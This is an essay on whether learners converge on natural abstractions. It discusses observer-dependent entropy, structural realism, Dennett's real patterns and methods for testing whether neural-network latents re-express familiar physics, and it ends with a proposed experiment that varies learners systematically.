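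The natural and convergent abstraction hypotheses make different predictions, although one could object that they describe the same thing, since wings evolve repeatedly only because of the properties of air. As capable learners become less alike, they should continue to agree on a variable if the system alone determines it, but agree less if agreement also depends on their similarity. Both hypotheses predict that similar learners will agree, so observing this has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and can't distinguish between them.

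Another problem is that whether a variable qualifies as an abstraction can depend on how the learner divides up the system. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a room, with small random differences in their positions. Either particle's position reveals the side, so the side meets Wentworth and Lorell's condition that any one observation is enough to work it out. But a physicist might describe the same particles by their centre of mass and their separation. The separation gives no information about the side, so in this description the side no longer meets the condition.

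Wentworth answers that physics is local. A physical learner's senses receive signals from particular places, not mixtures of signals from distant ones, so some ways of dividing the world are more natural than others. This argument is convincing for gases and gears, but less so for systems that physicists routinely describe with variables that combine distant parts, such as the centre of mass.

To agree, learners probably also need to make predictions over roughly similar distances and times. The speed of a gear, for example, affects the rest of the gearbox, but noise erases nearly all trace of it long before any signal reaches another galaxy.

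### Choices in thermodynamics

Temperature and entropy are the standard examples of natural abstractions, so it would be a serious objection if they depended on the observer. In classical physics, entropy seems to depend on the observer because positions and velocities are continuous, so there are infinitely many microstates. To count them, we have to divide the possible states into cells, and classical physics does not fix the size of the cells.

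The choice of cell size is mostly harmless. If we halve the size of every particle's cell, a gas of N particles has 2ᴺ times as many microstates and its entropy rises by N ln 2. But the entropy of every macrostate with N particles rises by the same amount, so the entropy differences that experiments measure stay the same.

The choice of macrovariables matters more. Suppose a partition divides a box in half, with one isotope of a gas on the left and the same number of atoms of another isotope on the right, at the same temperature and pressure. If we remove the partition, an observer who cannot distinguish the isotopes finds no change. For an observer who can, each isotope has doubled its volume, so the entropy has risen by N ln 2, where N is the total number of atoms.

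Neither observer is wrong. An observer with a membrane that lets only one isotope through can extract work from the mixing, and an observer without one can't. Entropy depends on what an observer can distinguish and control, but any two observers with the same abilities will agree on it. An observer who can distinguish the isotopes can also calculate the entropy that one who can't would assign. Velocity depends on the observer in a similar way, and few people conclude from this that motion is subjective.

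Another objection is that temperature has no single microscopic basis. In a dilute gas, it is proportional to the average kinetic energy of the molecules, but radiation also has a temperature and contains no molecules. Gas and radiation at the same temperature are related by the fact that no net heat flows between them when they are in contact.

The second law also depends on something outside the gas. Physicists usually explain why entropy rises towards the future and not the past by assuming that the universe began in a state of very low entropy. But this is an assumption about the world, and every learner in our universe shares the same past.

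### Relations and real patterns

The example of temperature suggests that relations may be better candidates for features of the world than individual variables. Philosophers call this view *structural realism*. John Worrall, who revived it in 1989, illustrated it with the history of light. Augustin Fresnel believed that light was a vibration in an elastic ether, and he calculated how much of it a glass surface reflects. James Clerk Maxwell's theory eventually replaced the ether with electric and magnetic fields, but Fresnel's equations survived.

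Learners with different coordinates can agree about relations. If two springs carry equal masses and one is four times as stiff as the other, the stiffer one oscillates at twice the frequency. Learners can discover this two-to-one ratio whether they track position, the force on the wall or some mixture of position and velocity, and they don't need a common unit of time.

In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman objected to an earlier version of structural realism. He argued that the claim that some relations with a certain structure exist is almost empty on its own, because we can define such relations on any collection with enough members. Networks have a similar problem, since an encoder that can be any function can make almost any system appear to follow a simple law. A structure is therefore informative only if its relations are connected to things learners can measure or do, such as counting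 cycles or releasing the mass from further out.

Which relations different networks share is an empirical question. Gröger and colleagues compared video models with language models and found, as with pictures, that agreement about which items are neighbours grew but overall similarity showed no systematic trend.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a more permissive criterion in 1991. On his account, a pattern in some data is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every data point, whether or not anyone has found that description. Suppose we record the position of a frictionless spring 1,000 times, to three digits. The list has 3,000 digits, but a formula with the spring's amplitude, frequency and starting point needs only a few dozen symbols, so the oscillation is a real pattern. Descriptions in other coordinates can be about as short, so the patterns they describe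 are real too. Dennett accepted that two observers could find different real patterns in the same data.

By this criterion, a variable can be a feature of the world even if learners do not converge on it. For example, honeybees dance to show other bees where to find flowers, and this pattern was real before any human noticed it. *Abstractions are not Natural* points out that humans needed years of study to understand the dance.

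Premise 4 is too simple, because agreement can also come from limits that all learners share. For example, two springs whose frequencies have an irrational ratio have a third constant of motion, but it is discontinuous, so any learner with imprecise measurements will ignore it. If all learners settle on the two energies, they agree partly because of the springs and partly because their measurements are imprecise.

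Watson (2023), in *On the Philosophy of Unsupervised Learning*, argues that methods such as clustering can help discover natural kinds, which are groupings that exist in nature and not only in our classifications. However, clusters can depend on the coordinates used to describe the data. For example, two nearly identical greys, one with a trace of red and the other with a trace of green, are close together when described by their amounts of red, green and blue light, but a third of the colour circle apart when described by hue.

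### Alternative physics, or familiar physics in other coordinates

When a network's variables match nothing in a textbook, the network may have found an alternative physics or expressed familiar physics in other coordinates. Boge and de Regt discuss this using two colour words that the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented. Something is "grue" if it is green and was observed before a certain date, or if it is blue and was not. "Bleen" swaps the colours. The words seem contrived, but a person who had grown up with them could define "green" as "grue if observed before the date, and otherwise bleen". Boge and de Regt compare switching between the two vocabularies to a change of coordinates, and argue that preferring one set of concepts requires further justification. They also think that networks might do better science with concepts that people find unnatural.

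Researchers can test whether a network's latents re-express the familiar state by training two models. One predicts the latents from the complete familiar state, and the other predicts the familiar state from the latents. Both have to predict accurately on new data.

| Familiar state predicts latents | Latents predict familiar state | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The same information in other coordinates |
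| Yes | No | A summary of familiar variables, as energy is of position and velocity |
| No | Yes | The familiar information plus something else |
| No | No | Partly different information, or a badly trained network |

No translation will be perfect, so the errors need a benchmark. Translating between two runs of the same network provides one.

If the latents contain something else, the researchers should check whether it matters. They can train one predictor on the familiar variables alone and another on those variables plus the latents. If the latents improve predictions even for recordings made with a different camera and preprocessing, the familiar description was probably incomplete, and the network may have found new physics. If the improvement disappears, the extra information was probably an artefact, like the spurious phase velocity that Lu and colleagues traced to their preprocessing.

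Another test removes a familiar quantity from the data. Boge and de Regt describe a network that learned to tell ordinary simulated collisions from ones that produced a hypothetical new particle. It received basic measurements of the outgoing particles, but not the invariant mass, which physicists calculate from such measurements to identify short-lived particles. Chang and colleagues then reweighted the collisions so that every mass was equally common, and the previously very successful network began to fail. It had evidently been using the mass. If a network with strange latents fails in the same way, it probably depends on the familiar quantity in another form. But researchers can remove only quantities they already know about, and reweighting can also change the distributions of other quantities.

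Re-expressing physics can still be valuable. Newton's, Lagrange's and Hamilton's versions of mechanics give the same predictions for a spring, but each makes different problems easier to solve.

### A stronger experiment

*The Plan*, a 2025 update on Wentworth's research, proposes to work out how trained networks represent patterns in their data, then look inside networks trained on real-world data to learn about natural abstractions. This requires knowing how much of what is found in a network comes from the network itself. Researchers could measure this by systematically varying the learners.

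Combining three sensors, three architectures and three objectives would give 27 kinds of learner for each physical system. For a spring, the sensors could be a camera, a force gauge on the wall and a device that measures only the mass's distance from the centre. The objectives could be to predict the next moment, predict a much later one, and bring the mass to rest. None of the networks would contain a Hamiltonian or any other built-in conserved quantity. The researchers would train each kind from several random starts and publish every run.

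The test systems should be chosen at random. A program could generate several hundred mechanical devices, some frictionless, some losing energy and some driven from outside, and select 30 of them. A few should obey altered laws under which the textbook energy changes but another quantity stays constant. If a learner outputs the textbook energy as the conserved quantity for one of these, the result comes from a prior rather than the data.

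The researchers should register their predictions in advance, along with their definition of general ability and the accuracy they require of a translation. For the spring, they might predict that all the learners will encode the energy, but that those with the distance sensor will be unable to tell left from right. The most informative prediction is about how agreement changes as the learners become less alike. Suppose learners that differ only in their random initialization score 0.9 on a measure of agreement. The score should stay near 0.9 for learners with different sensors, architectures and objectives if the system determines the variable, but it should fall if the convergent abstraction hypothesis is right. How far it falls for each kind of difference would show what the agreement depends on.

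The researchers should compare the learners with each other before comparing them with physics, so they don't overlook a shared variable that has no name. The people who then match latents to physical quantities should not know which system the latents came from. For each of ten systems, they could receive ten formulas of similar length, only one of which is correct. Someone guessing at random would get at least eight of the ten right less than once in a million attempts.

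Many of the learners would probably fail. Boge and de Regt find that anomaly-detection methods that use little theory are sensitive to changes in the loss and the data, and that the usual remedy is to build in expectations about what the anomalies will look like. Doing so would defeat the purpose of this experiment, so the researchers would need many runs and a rule for classifying failures. A learner that predicts well on new data but has no variable for energy is evidence against convergence, while one that predicts badly may simply have learned too little.
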